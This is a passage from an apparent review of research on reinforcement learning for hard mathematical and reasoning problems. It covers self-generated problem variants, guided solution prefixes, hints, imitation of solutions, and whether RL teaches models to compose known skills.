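All these experiments needed a supply of suitable easier problems. When none exists, a model can try to write its own. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding proofs in the formal language Lean, does this for one target problem at a time (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). If a long search finds no proof, the system generates many variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and trains on them with RL. After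 this training, it can often prove the original. Lean checks every proof automatically, so the variants don't need an answer key.

AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. Training on variants of each problem raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof used this method to solve three problems, taking two to three days on each, but solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

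Some of this gain could come from the extra compute, since 50 TPU days is 100 times as much as 12 TPU hours. Earlier, searching 360 times longer without training on variants had added 10.5 percentage points. The results show that training on variants is a productive use of a very large compute budget, but not how much better it is than an equally long search.

Other systems write problems without a specific target problem and select them by difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) discards any self-written problem that the model solves in none or all of eight attempts. *Question Begets Question* (2026) compares starting points for new mathematics problems. Writing variants of problems that the model had solved 8 to 15 times out of 16 worked best. With variants of problems solved only 1 to 7 times, performance peaked midway through the 20 planned rounds and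 then declined, because too many of the new problems were too hard for the model. This result is consistent with the case for small steps.

A problem of the right difficulty can still be useless as preparation for a given task. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, therefore reward the writer of the problems for progress on the hard task itself. They worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and competition problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model acts as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers, without ever seeing the hard problems. The student trains on a set for 10 RL steps, and the teacher's reward is

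student's accuracy on a sample of 64 hard problems after training − its accuracy before training.

The student then returns to its earlier state. Once the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the improved student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to find questions that improve that student further.

One more correct answer among the 64 hard problems raises the reward by about 0.016, so the teacher can learn from very small improvements. But if no student ever solved a hard problem, every set of questions would earn the same reward, and the teacher would have nothing to learn from, like a model with an all-fail group. The method therefore needs hard problems that students can occasionally solve after a little practice.

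Training on the teacher's questions raised pass@1 about fourfold and pass@32 about twofold on held-out hard MATH problems. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, it raised pass@1 by a factor of 2 and pass@32 by a factor of 1.5. Training directly on the hard problems brought only marginal gains. The starting rates were so low that the model probably still failed most of these problems even after training on the teacher's questions. The questions also helped on a third collection that wasn't used to train the teacher.

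Sundaram and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher for the difficulty of its questions, as many similar systems do. *TTSR* (2026), for example, favours questions that are neither trivial nor impossible for the student. In Sundaram and colleagues' experiments, such rewards tended to make training unstable and the questions repetitive.

The teacher's questions could help even when most of its answers were wrong. Clear questions of suitable difficulty mattered more than correct answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that easier problems help by teaching the procedure the hard ones need, because a reward for matching a wrong answer doesn't directly reinforce correct reasoning. Some of the benefit may have come from practice that drew out methods the model already had.

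## Can part of a solution make an unsolved problem trainable?

Suitable easier problems can be hard to find, but many hard problems come with a known solution. A developer can show the model the opening of that solution and let it finish. If the model sometimes reaches the right answer, GRPO can reinforce those successes. But nobody will supply the opening once the model is in use, so this training is worthwhile only if it also helps the model solve the problem from the beginning.

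### Training from a guided prefix

Qu and colleagues developed a method of this kind, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), for the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed in all 128 attempts. Encouraging exploration had done little for these problems, and adding easy problems had slowed progress on them. POPE works as follows:

1. Take a known solution to each problem, such as one that a person wrote, and mark several evenly spaced points in it.
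2. Let the base model continue from each point, and keep the shortest opening from which it reaches the right answer at least once. This opening is the guided prefix. If none works, choose a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put the prefix in the prompt after the problem, with an instruction to study the partial solution and carry on from where it stops.
4. Run GRPO on the guided problems and the original ones in equal numbers.

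The prefix is part of the prompt, and GRPO adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model writes after the prompt, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the prefix. In one example, the task is to find the smallest upper limit on a certain sum. The prefix begins constructing a sequence of numbers (1, x, x² and so on) that brings the sum close to a particular value, so the limit can't be lower than that value. The model continues from there and earns a reward for reaching the right answer.

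Qu and colleagues tested the trained models on the hard problems, on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. All of these scores come from attempts without a prefix:

| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 77.29% | 29.06% | 52.99% |
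| Hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 81.43% | 31.04% | 63.79% |
| Hard and guided | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 82.61% | 37.81% | 67.49% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 83.79% | 37.03% | 60.07% |
| Hard, guided and about 1,000 easy | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 84.31% | 40.45% | 70.38% |

On the hard problems, ordinary RL raised the base model's pass@16 by 25 percentage points. Guidance added about 10 more, less than a third of the total gain.

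Guidance made a bigger difference when the training data also contained many easy problems, raising pass@1 on the hard problems from 2.24% to 13.98%. This was close to the 15.50% that guided training reached without easy problems. Guided versions of the hard problems earn rewards early, so the easy problems no longer provide almost all of the useful updates.

The hard problems in the table are also the training problems. A model that trains on the same problems many times could improve partly by learning their answers, so the AIME and HMMT contests are a better test of general skill. Guidance added little on AIME once the training data included easy problems, but on HMMT it added 3 points to pass@1 and 10 to pass@16.

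### Why learning carries over to the original problem

A guided rollout starts from a point where the model has some chance of finishing, so RL can make it better at finishing. An unguided attempt then only has to reach a similar point, and the model can complete the solution from there. Qu and colleagues call this stitching.

Learning to finish a solution may not be enough unless the model also becomes more likely to find the key step. Suppose a model finds the key step once in 10,000 attempts and, when it does, finishes correctly one time in five. It solves the problem once in 50,000 attempts. If guided training raises the finishing rate to 90%, the model solves the problem about once in 11,000 attempts. With eight rollouts per group, RL would still need about 1,400 visits to the problem, on average, to produce one unguided success.

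Qu and colleagues think this happens because of how reasoning models write. After receiving a prefix, a model often restates part of it, checks it or goes back to an earlier step. It therefore writes, in its own words, some of what an unguided attempt would need, and training reinforces that text when the answer is correct. The guided and unguided attempts begin to overlap, so success in one makes success in the other more likely.

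To test this, they changed the instruction to tell the model to use the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin with the next step. The model trained with this instruction solved more of the guided problems than the one trained with the original, but its pass@32 on the unguided problems was lower. The overlap explanation predicts this, but there is another possible reason. The guided problems had become easier, so they may have crowded out the unguided ones, as ordinary easy problems do.

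The two models' unguided answers to the problem about the sum also differed. The model with the original instruction looked for patterns that would maximize the sum, which was the approach in the prefix. The other tried making all the numbers equal. Neither used the specific sequence from the prefix, so if the first model learned from the prefix, it learned the general approach.

### Reusing the model's own rare successes

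POPE needs solutions from an outside source. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gets them by sampling the base model until it succeeds. Setlur also co-led the research on POPE.

The researchers chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem. They cut three prefixes from each solution, each ending at a random point between 40% and 80% of the solution's length. They trained the model on the resulting 3,000 guided problems and the 1,000 originals, again without training it to reproduce the prefixes.

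The only outside information is the answer key, which ordinary RL needs too. But finding such rare successes takes many rollouts, and some of the solutions may be lucky guesses.

Setlur and colleagues counted the compute used for this sampling when they compared methods. The strongest alternative fine-tuned the model on the same correct solutions and then ran ordinary RL. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with about half the compute. With equal compute, its accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME 2025, it raised the Llama model's pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3%.

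The prefixes can also come from another model. Prefixes from Qwen worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own and took less compute to collect. Llama's prefixes were less useful to Qwen, perhaps because Llama is the weaker model and its solutions contained fewer good ideas.

In separate experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on guided problems, and it still got better at the original ones, an effect they call back-generalization. The effect took more training to appear when all the prefixes were long, because the model then practised only the last part of each solution.

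They argue that stitching can't fully explain this, because the model also changed how it began its unguided attempts. In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks, and at first the model used it in almost 90% of its guided answers. During training it used that theorem less and came to favour another that had appeared in under 2% of its answers. Its unguided attempts changed in the same way. These keyword counts cover only two problems, but they suggest that the model was not simply learning to imitate the prefix.

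In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues used two problems that require similar reasoning about networks. The first is to find how many games each team in a two-division league must play so that all teams play the same number. The second is to determine when 300 people can form new friendships so that everyone has the same number of friends. They trained the model to solve the league problem with the friendship problem and its solution in the prompt. Afterwards, its pass@4 was 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had not been trained to solve. After ordinary RL on the league problem alone, pass@4 on that problem was only 18%. When the two problems in the prompt were unrelated, the extra one brought no such benefit.

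The probability of the friendship solution in the prompt barely changed during this training. The model learned to write a different solution with the same answer, so memorising the text doesn't explain the result.

The term "stitching" makes Qu and colleagues' idea of overlap sound further from these findings than it is. Their explanation also relies on shared weights to carry learning from guided attempts to unguided ones. PrefixRL adds evidence that this transfer can change the model's choice of strategy from the start.

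### Hints that disappear after training

A hint can also describe an approach without giving the exact start of a solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a method in which the model writes its own hints. If all its rollouts on a problem fail, the model reads a correct solution, condenses it into a short plan, and tries again with the plan in the prompt. If every attempt still fails, it writes a more detailed plan, with up to three levels of detail. The model gets no hints at test time.

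Despite the name "self-hinting", the correct solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO. A lighter version, which uses the model's results from the previous pass through the data to set how detailed the hints are, took 1.2 times as long.

SAGE scored modestly higher than GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy of 23.9% against 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.0% against 68.7% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each model did better with its own hints than with hints from GPT-5.2, which led both models to score slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2's hints gave away too much.

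*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to measure this. Its "hint reliance" compares how probable a correct solution is with the hint and without it:

ρ = average over correct hinted rollouts of [log π(rollout | problem and hint) − log π(rollout | problem)].

If the success rate is p_h with the hint and p without it, then

p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ).

For example, if the model succeeds in 50% of attempts with the hint and the reliance is 2, it must already solve the original problem in at least 6.8% of attempts. When reliance is low, therefore, the hint has led to solutions the model could plausibly have found alone, and reinforcing them should also help without the hint.

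The same inequality limits this approach for problems the model almost never solves. If p is one in a million, a hint that raises success to 50% must have a reliance of at least 13, so it can't be nearly unnecessary. Low reliance is a sensible goal for problems just beyond the model's reach, but much harder problems require hints that change what the model does.

The method trains a second model to write hints from the correct solution and one failed attempt. This model is rewarded when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, and when reliance on the hints is low. With the reliance term, the hints became shorter and more general. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, the general hint was to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, while the hint written without the term gave coordinates and the equations to set up. The more specific hint led to success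 in 38% of training attempts, against 13% for the general one, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher across the six benchmarks when trained with the general style (44.2% against 42.7%). Each training step took 2.6 times as long as with GRPO for that model, and 3.8 times as long for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

*KnowRL* (2026) describes other methods that lengthen or shorten the hint as the model's needs change, or ask a stronger model for general principles. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use no correct solutions. When every answer in a group is wrong, they list those answers in the prompt, tell the model to avoid them and sample another group. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this beat extra rollouts without the list by 7.29 points in pass@1 across six benchmarks. The method needs little data because its information comes from the answer checker. But the list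 rules out only a few wrong answers and doesn't suggest how to solve the problem, so it probably helps most when the model keeps making the same few errors.

### Imitating the full solution

If a correct solution is available, the obvious alternative is to train the model to reproduce it. When Qu and colleagues tried this with the hard problems, pass@1 on those problems was 2.00%, compared with 15.50% with POPE. Pass@1 on AIME 2025 fell to 33.89%, from the base model's 48.13%.

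They blame the difference between the known solutions and the model's own way of reasoning. A published solution usually leaves out the false starts and checks that a reasoning model uses to reach an answer. After several passes through these solutions, the model memorises them and its outputs become less varied, which leaves RL little to explore. If this training stops early, the model can't reliably write in either style.

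They also tried a closer match, training the model to reproduce the prefix followed by its own successful continuation. This did better, scoring 5.14% on the hard problems and 38.12% on AIME, but was still worse than ordinary RL. Running RL afterwards didn't help much, because the model's outputs had already become too uniform.

Liao and colleagues saw similar damage when they fine-tuned models on R1's solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on the six benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 41.5%.

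Imitation can work with more suitable solutions. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on long solutions by a larger Qwen model. As the larger model wrote each solution, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with a reference. When the larger model stopped making progress, the system cut the text back to the last useful step, added a hint in that model's style and let the model continue. The finished text reads like one successful line of reasoning.

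The model trained on these repaired solutions scored 64.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.0% for one trained on the larger model's unedited attempts, a difference of 11 correct answers out of 240. Both scores are far above the 33.89% that Qu and colleagues got from imitation, and the higher one is slightly above POPE's best result, though the test settings differed.

The poor results therefore don't show that imitation is a bad way to learn hard mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues had about 2,000 solutions in a style that suited the model, while Qu and colleagues had 256 hard problems. Mahdavi's group also used far more outside help, from two stronger models as well as the reference solutions. With their approach, the smaller model never has to succeed during training, so it can learn from proofs that no simple program can check. Repairing the solutions raised the model's average mark on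 olympiad proofs from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7, so it still failed most of them.

### Who makes the discovery?

When a model learns to solve a problem with a prefix, RL may have taught it to continue the solution while the prefix supplied the difficult idea. Setlur and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to prove how large the difference between solving with and without a prefix can be. The model is rewarded only if it guesses every digit of a hidden binary string. If the string has 30 digits, a random guess succeeds about once in a billion attempts.

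Now suppose the model sees the first 29 digits. It guesses the last one correctly half the time, so RL can soon teach it that digit. It then sees 28 digits and learns the 29th, and so on back to the first. If one success is enough to learn each digit, the whole string takes about 60 attempts. But someone had to know the string to provide the prefixes, so RL has taught the model to produce it unaided but has not discovered it.

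POPE's prefixes do something similar for real problems. The method looks for an opening, written by someone else, from which the base model has already succeeded. Where it finds one, the model could complete the solution before RL began. In PrefixRL, the base model had produced the whole solution itself, so all 1,000 problems were solvable with enough sampling despite 512 failures. RL then made these very rare successes common, which is a form of elicitation, even if some of the final strategies were not in the prefixes.

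Performance on new problems is better evidence that a model has learned to find ideas for itself. The gains on AIME and HMMT are encouraging, but the base model could already solve 77% of the AIME problems and 53% of the HMMT problems within 16 attempts. Much of the improvement could therefore come from solving those problems more reliably.

A prefix also helps only if the model can understand and use it. Qu and colleagues expect their method to fail on problems that require knowledge the model doesn't have. They suggest that the model may have to learn directly from the solution in those cases. The difficulty would then be avoiding the memorisation and loss of variety they saw.

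## Can RL combine known skills into one the model lacks?

A guided prefix supplies part of a solution that the model would almost never find alone. In other tasks, the model can do every operation the solution requires but fails when it has to do several in a row. Researchers call each operation an atomic skill. Composition means carrying out several in sequence, each using the result of the one before. If RL can teach a model composition, it could extend what the model can do without anyone supplying a new idea.

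The most direct test is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which taught a model single operations and then used RL to train it on pairs of them. The model could then handle longer sequences as well. But in other experiments, models mostly did not combine skills they had learned separately.

### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan and colleagues used 25 short Python functions that each change a string, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters. They gave the functions names such as func_16 so that a model can't guess what they do from their names.

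In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the functions one at a time. The team showed it a function's code and a random string of 3 to 10 characters, and asked for the output. They sampled ten answers to each of 50,000 such problems, dropped the problems that the model always got right, and kept the correct answers to the rest. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these roughly 116,000 answers. To reproduce them, the model had to learn what each function's name stood for. This method, supervised training on a model's own rollouts with the wrong ones discarded, is called rejection fine-tuning.

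In the second stage, the model got problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) without seeing the code, and received an outcome reward for the final string. The team used only some of the functions in this stage and built the test problems from the others. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had never practised combining them.

The depth of a problem is the number of functions in it. Here is one of depth 3:

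func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

The innermost function comes first:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, which turns htoek into htk.
2. func_14 doubles every character, which gives hhttkk.
3. func_10 makes the characters alternately lower and upper case, which gives hHtTkK.

Before the second stage, the model answered hToEk. It had only changed the case of the original string, and it attributed this change to func_14. A version trained with RL on single functions left out the doubling and answered hTk. A version trained with RL on pairs got the right answer, though it first applied the last two functions to a string that still had its vowels, then went back to remove them.

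### Training on pairs

The team tried several versions of the second stage, all starting from the same model:

| Second stage | Accuracy at depth 2 | Accuracy at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27–30% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, so the model's failure at depth 3 wasn't due to poor knowledge of the functions. RL on pairs also raised accuracy at depths the model had never trained on, from about 5% to 30% at depth 3 and from about 1% to 15% at depth 4. Mixing single functions and pairs worked about as well as pairs alone.

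Rejection fine-tuning used the same pairs as RL and went through several rounds, each with new rollouts from the latest model. Its poor result shows that training on correct solutions to pairs isn't enough. One possible reason is that a model can skip a function and still get the right answer, for example when the function removes repeated letters and the string has none. Rejection fine-tuning keeps these lucky answers and discards the failures the shortcut causes on other problems, whereas RL penalises those failures. The comparison can't confirm this explanation because the two methods also differed in other ways. For example, RL sampled fresh rollouts for every batch of 16 problems and used a learning rate 20 times lower.

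To see how the models failed, Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort their answers at depth 3. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the composition altogether, typically stopping after one function. More than 35% misread how the functions fitted together. The figures were similar after RL on single functions and after rejection fine-tuning on pairs. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the composition and 28.1% were correct. In another 55%, the model followed the right plan but made a mistake in one of the functions.

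Those mistakes are more common than you would expect from the 90% accuracy on single functions. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the model would solve 73% of the problems at depth 3. But nested functions can produce much longer and odder strings than the model saw in the first stage. For example, one function puts brackets around every character, and another joins several copies of the string together.

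The first stage may also have caused some of the problem that the second stage fixed. It trained the model on more than 100,000 answers that each dealt with one function and then stopped. Llama had probably seen plenty of nested functions in its pre-training code, so RL on pairs may partly have undone a habit of stopping too soon. If so, some of the improvement came from eliciting a skill Llama already had.

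### The reply to the sceptics

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues made the same comparison with up to 1,024 attempts on 256 problems at each depth. The base model caught up at depths 1 and 2. At greater depths, the gap between the base and RL-trained models widened as the number of attempts rose, growing at depth 5 from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. RL on single functions produced no such gap.

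They argue that earlier studies missed this effect because of the problems those studies used. If the base model can already solve most of a benchmark within a few hundred attempts, RL can raise the reward by making those solutions more common, without the model having to learn anything else. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can also hide a new skill, because the average score mostly reflects problems that don't need it.

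This argument explains why the set of problems a model can solve might not grow, but not why it shrank in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Interference between problems is a better explanation for the shrinkage.

A widening gap is also weaker evidence of a new skill than it looks, because the gap can keep widening over many attempts even when RL only makes rare solutions more common. Suppose RL raises the success rate on every problem from 0.01% to 1%. The gap is about one point with one attempt per problem and about 90 points with 1,024, when the trained model solves almost everything and the base model about 10%. With 50,000 attempts, the base model would solve 99% of the problems, which would nearly close the gap.

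The experiment's main limit is that the base model sometimes solved the deeper problems. An average success rate of 1% at depth 4 means about ten successes in 1,000 attempts, although some problems will have had many more than others. RL on pairs also depended on the model solving some pairs from the start, since it couldn't have started learning without any successes. At depths 7 and 8 the base model was much closer to zero, but the trained model solved no more than a few per cent of those problems even with about 1,000 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that RL can make a rare and unreliable procedure work fairly often, even on functions the model hadn't practised combining, but it doesn't show that RL can create a procedure the model lacks entirely.

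### From strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice at combining string functions helps with a different task, Countdown. In Countdown, a model gets a few numbers and has to combine them using the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, it can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14.

They fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both tasks and then ran RL on strings alone. With three numbers, the results were:

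| Training | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic skills in both tasks | about 17% |
| The same, then RL on single string functions | about 20% |
| The same, then RL on single functions and pairs | 35% |

The model trained on pairs solved about 6% of Countdown puzzles with four numbers, and the others solved almost none. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no basic training in Countdown failed completely.

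The middle row is a control, and it shows that RL on strings in general accounts for only a small part of the gain. It is less clear what the model carried over to Countdown. In Countdown the model has to search for the right operations, whereas a string problem states which functions to apply and in what order. The model may have learned something general, such as keeping track of intermediate results or not stopping after one step.

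### Skills that stayed separate

A result from mathematics is less encouraging. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark paper by several of the Manufactoria researchers, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of problem at a time, with 500 problems of each kind. It then tested the model on problems that required the two skills together.

The model improved a great deal on some of the separate skills. For instance, its accuracy on a polygon rotation task rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But its accuracy on problems that combined skills barely changed in most cases.

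One pairing joined two skills, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as:

f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1

g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The first factorises as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second as (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. RL on the separate skills did not improve performance on these problems.

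Sun and colleagues suspect that RL fits the model too closely to the patterns within each skill. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the training never rewarded the model for combining skills. This fits their own finding that RL on single functions left their model near zero at depth 3.

But the two experiments differ in more than the reward. Once a model has learned the string functions, it only has to apply them in the order given. The OMEGA problems are designed so that applying known skills in sequence isn't enough. In the example above, the only real root of f is 1, and the real roots of g are 2 and −2. A model that found these roots and looked for a match would miss the common factor x² + 1. To find it, the model has to use the fact that polynomials can share a factor with no real roots, which it wouldn't learn from either skill separately.

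Two of the pairings did bring larger gains. Accuracy rose from 30% to 38% when the model trained on a type of probability problem and on matrix rank, and from 5% to 20% when it trained on rotating polygons and on matching patterns of letters. OMEGA then replaced one or both skills in each pair with others. Replacing one skill reduced the gain to between −1 and +5 points, and replacing both made the model worse than before training. This suggests that the gains came from the particular skills and not from RL in general. But each test had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 8 points is two to four extra correct answers.

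### Does training have to reward composition?

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* tests this more directly. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the string functions and added ten routing mechanisms, which determine where each intermediate result goes. In f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), for example, the last function needs the results of both the others. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions of depth 3, then ran 300 steps of RL on either single operations or new problems of depth 3. On unseen combinations of depth 4, the results were:

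| Training | Accuracy at depth 4 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on single operations | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on combinations | 42.6% |

Rewarding combinations helps a lot, but it isn't necessary. Practice on single operations tripled accuracy, probably because this model's fine-tuning had already included worked combinations and it mainly needed to make fewer mistakes.

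Kong and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rewarding combinations helps. Take some choice that a model can make partway through a solution, such as passing on the latest result instead of the original string. Let p be the share of rollouts that contain this choice, s the overall success rate, and Δ the success rate of rollouts with the choice minus that of rollouts without it. Among the successful rollouts, the choice is more common than p by

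p(1 − p)Δ / s.

Suppose the model chooses to pass on an intermediate result in 10% of rollouts, and rollouts succeed 50% of the time when it does and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The overall success rate s is then 9.5%, and about 53% of the successes include that choice. RL reinforces those successes, so the choice quickly becomes more common. A problem with a single function has no intermediate result to pass on, so the choice never comes up and RL can't reinforce it.

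In another experiment, the team removed from the RL data every combination that included any of eight functions. The model then did worse on problems that needed those functions. Adding the eight functions back on their own didn't restore its performance on deeper problems, but adding back combinations that contained them largely did. Results for the routing mechanisms were similar.

The team also varied how much the combinations in fine-tuning overlapped with those in RL. The model did best on unseen combinations when the two sets did not overlap, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination in RL. This supports Yuan and colleagues' point that RL teaches little on problems the model can already solve.

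The same pattern appears outside string functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to update data structures such as lists. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert a number into a list. In a longer one, it might have to start with [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. With positions counted from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

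RL on single steps made the model better at single steps but hardly helped with sequences, while RL on sequences helped with both. Similarly, in a small test of calling software tools, training on requests that needed one call didn't prepare the model well for requests that needed several.

Two other results show that composition doesn't always need a special reward. On BouncingSim, a model that had practised separate kinds of motion could write programs for scenes that combined them. In *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), RL on ordinary mathematics problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.3 points on ordinary problems and by 6.6 points on pairs of problems chained together. Most mathematics problems take several steps, so ordinary training already rewards some composition.

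Xu and colleagues then used chained problems for training, in which the second problem depends on the answer to the first. For example, the first part defines X as the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. These values are 2 and 5, so X is 7. Y is then defined as X − 6, and the second part asks the model to simplify an expression in which Y has replaced the number 1. The model can't finish the second part without solving the first, and the final answer is still the known answer to the second problem.

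They trained Qwen3-4B-Base either on ordinary problems or on chained pairs, and tested it on chains of three. The model trained on ordinary problems got 40.3% right, and the model trained on pairs got 69.4%. Larger models also improved, but by less. On ordinary mathematics and science benchmarks, average accuracy was 28.1% after ordinary training and 30.3% after training on pairs, with the same number of training problems. It was 24.8% when they put two unconnected problems in each prompt, and 28.0% when they gave the model the answer to the first problem in a pair. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to work out a result and then use it.

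This is the best evidence that rewarding composition helps on real mathematics, but it concerns problems that are too easy, not too hard. The team chained problems together because, late in training, every rollout was correct on about 75% of the original problems, so the model learned nothing from them. Only about 5% had no correct rollouts. Even on chains of three, the model with ordinary training was already right 40% of the time.

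### Where composition breaks down

Even when training rewards composition, some combinations of skills are much harder to learn than others. He et al. represent each task as a graph and compare three kinds of graph. Each point is one use of a skill, and each arrow shows that one step needs the result of another.

The simplest is a chain that repeats one skill, such as inserting many items into a list. Longer chains are harder because one early mistake spoils everything after it. The model trained on sequences with 5 to 10 items or operations, and its accuracy fell as the test sequences grew towards 30. Chains that mix insertions and deletions also require switching between skills. RL on single steps gave little or no improvement over the base model on these mixed chains, and the same was true for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

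The hardest graphs split into branches that later merge. The task was to build a segment tree, which stores a summary of each section of a list, such as its total. The model had to work on separate sections, then find and combine their results, which could be far back in its text. It could do single steps almost perfectly, but after RL on those steps, its accuracy on the whole task soon dropped to almost zero as the lists grew longer. RL on whole tasks worked much better, but accuracy still fell sharply with length.

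He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the chance of failure:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, measured on the kinds of step in the training data. C measures how well that data covers the steps in whole tasks. Each situation has a ratio, which is the average number of times it arises in a correct solution divided by its share of the training data. C is the largest of these ratios, and it is at least T for a task of T steps.

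With an error rate of 1% and a task of 30 steps, the limit is 30% at best. If some situation arises once in every solution but makes up only one in 1,000 training examples, C is at least 1,000. This puts the limit above 100%, so good performance on single steps doesn't guarantee any success on the whole task. Switching between skills can create such rare situations, and merging branches can create ones that single-step training never includes. The reverse inference avoids this problem, because a model that usually completes the whole task must usually get the first step right.

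Many of the string and data-structure tests are simply longer than the training tasks. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticise earlier work, including Yuan and colleagues' experiments, for treating composition as just applying one skill after another. A model that goes from combining two functions to combining three is repeating a familiar pattern more times. Park and colleagues asked whether RL also helps a model combine familiar operations in a new pattern of the same length.

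Park and colleagues used Countdown because every solution has a clear tree structure. In A/B + C, for example, the addition joins the result of a division to a single number. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

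To test new patterns, Park and colleagues removed all puzzles based on A/B + C from the training data, along with the four-number patterns that extend it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. Before RL, the model could write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. RL seems to have taught it when to use the pattern. Park and colleagues don't claim to settle whether the skill was new or hidden.

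The shape of the expression tree affected difficulty more than the number of operations did. The easiest four-number patterns combined two results that each came from two numbers. The hardest put a single number first and a three-number calculation second, as in A/(B − C/D). One example is the well-known puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, whose solution is 8/(3 − 8/3). The model has to write "8/" before it has written the divisor, which equals 1/3 and so brings the result to 24.

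Among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers that ended in a division, 88% were right for balanced patterns, 77% when the three-number part came first and 61% when it came second. The differences were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 91%, 83% and 80%. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning learned the patterns in a different order, so their difficulty depends partly on the training method.

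Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that proves theorems in Lean, shows a similar tendency. Among proofs that split into two parts, the second part was longer in 35% of those in its supervised training data, but in only 29% of those the model wrote for the same theorems after RL. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown results because Park and colleagues had no copy of the model from just before RL and had to compare its proofs with the training data instead.

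A sequence may also include an operation that the model has never learned. He and colleagues tested their models on such tasks, such as organising points in several dimensions when training had covered only single numbers. RL on sequences improved scores on these tasks only modestly.

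## What must the base model already have?

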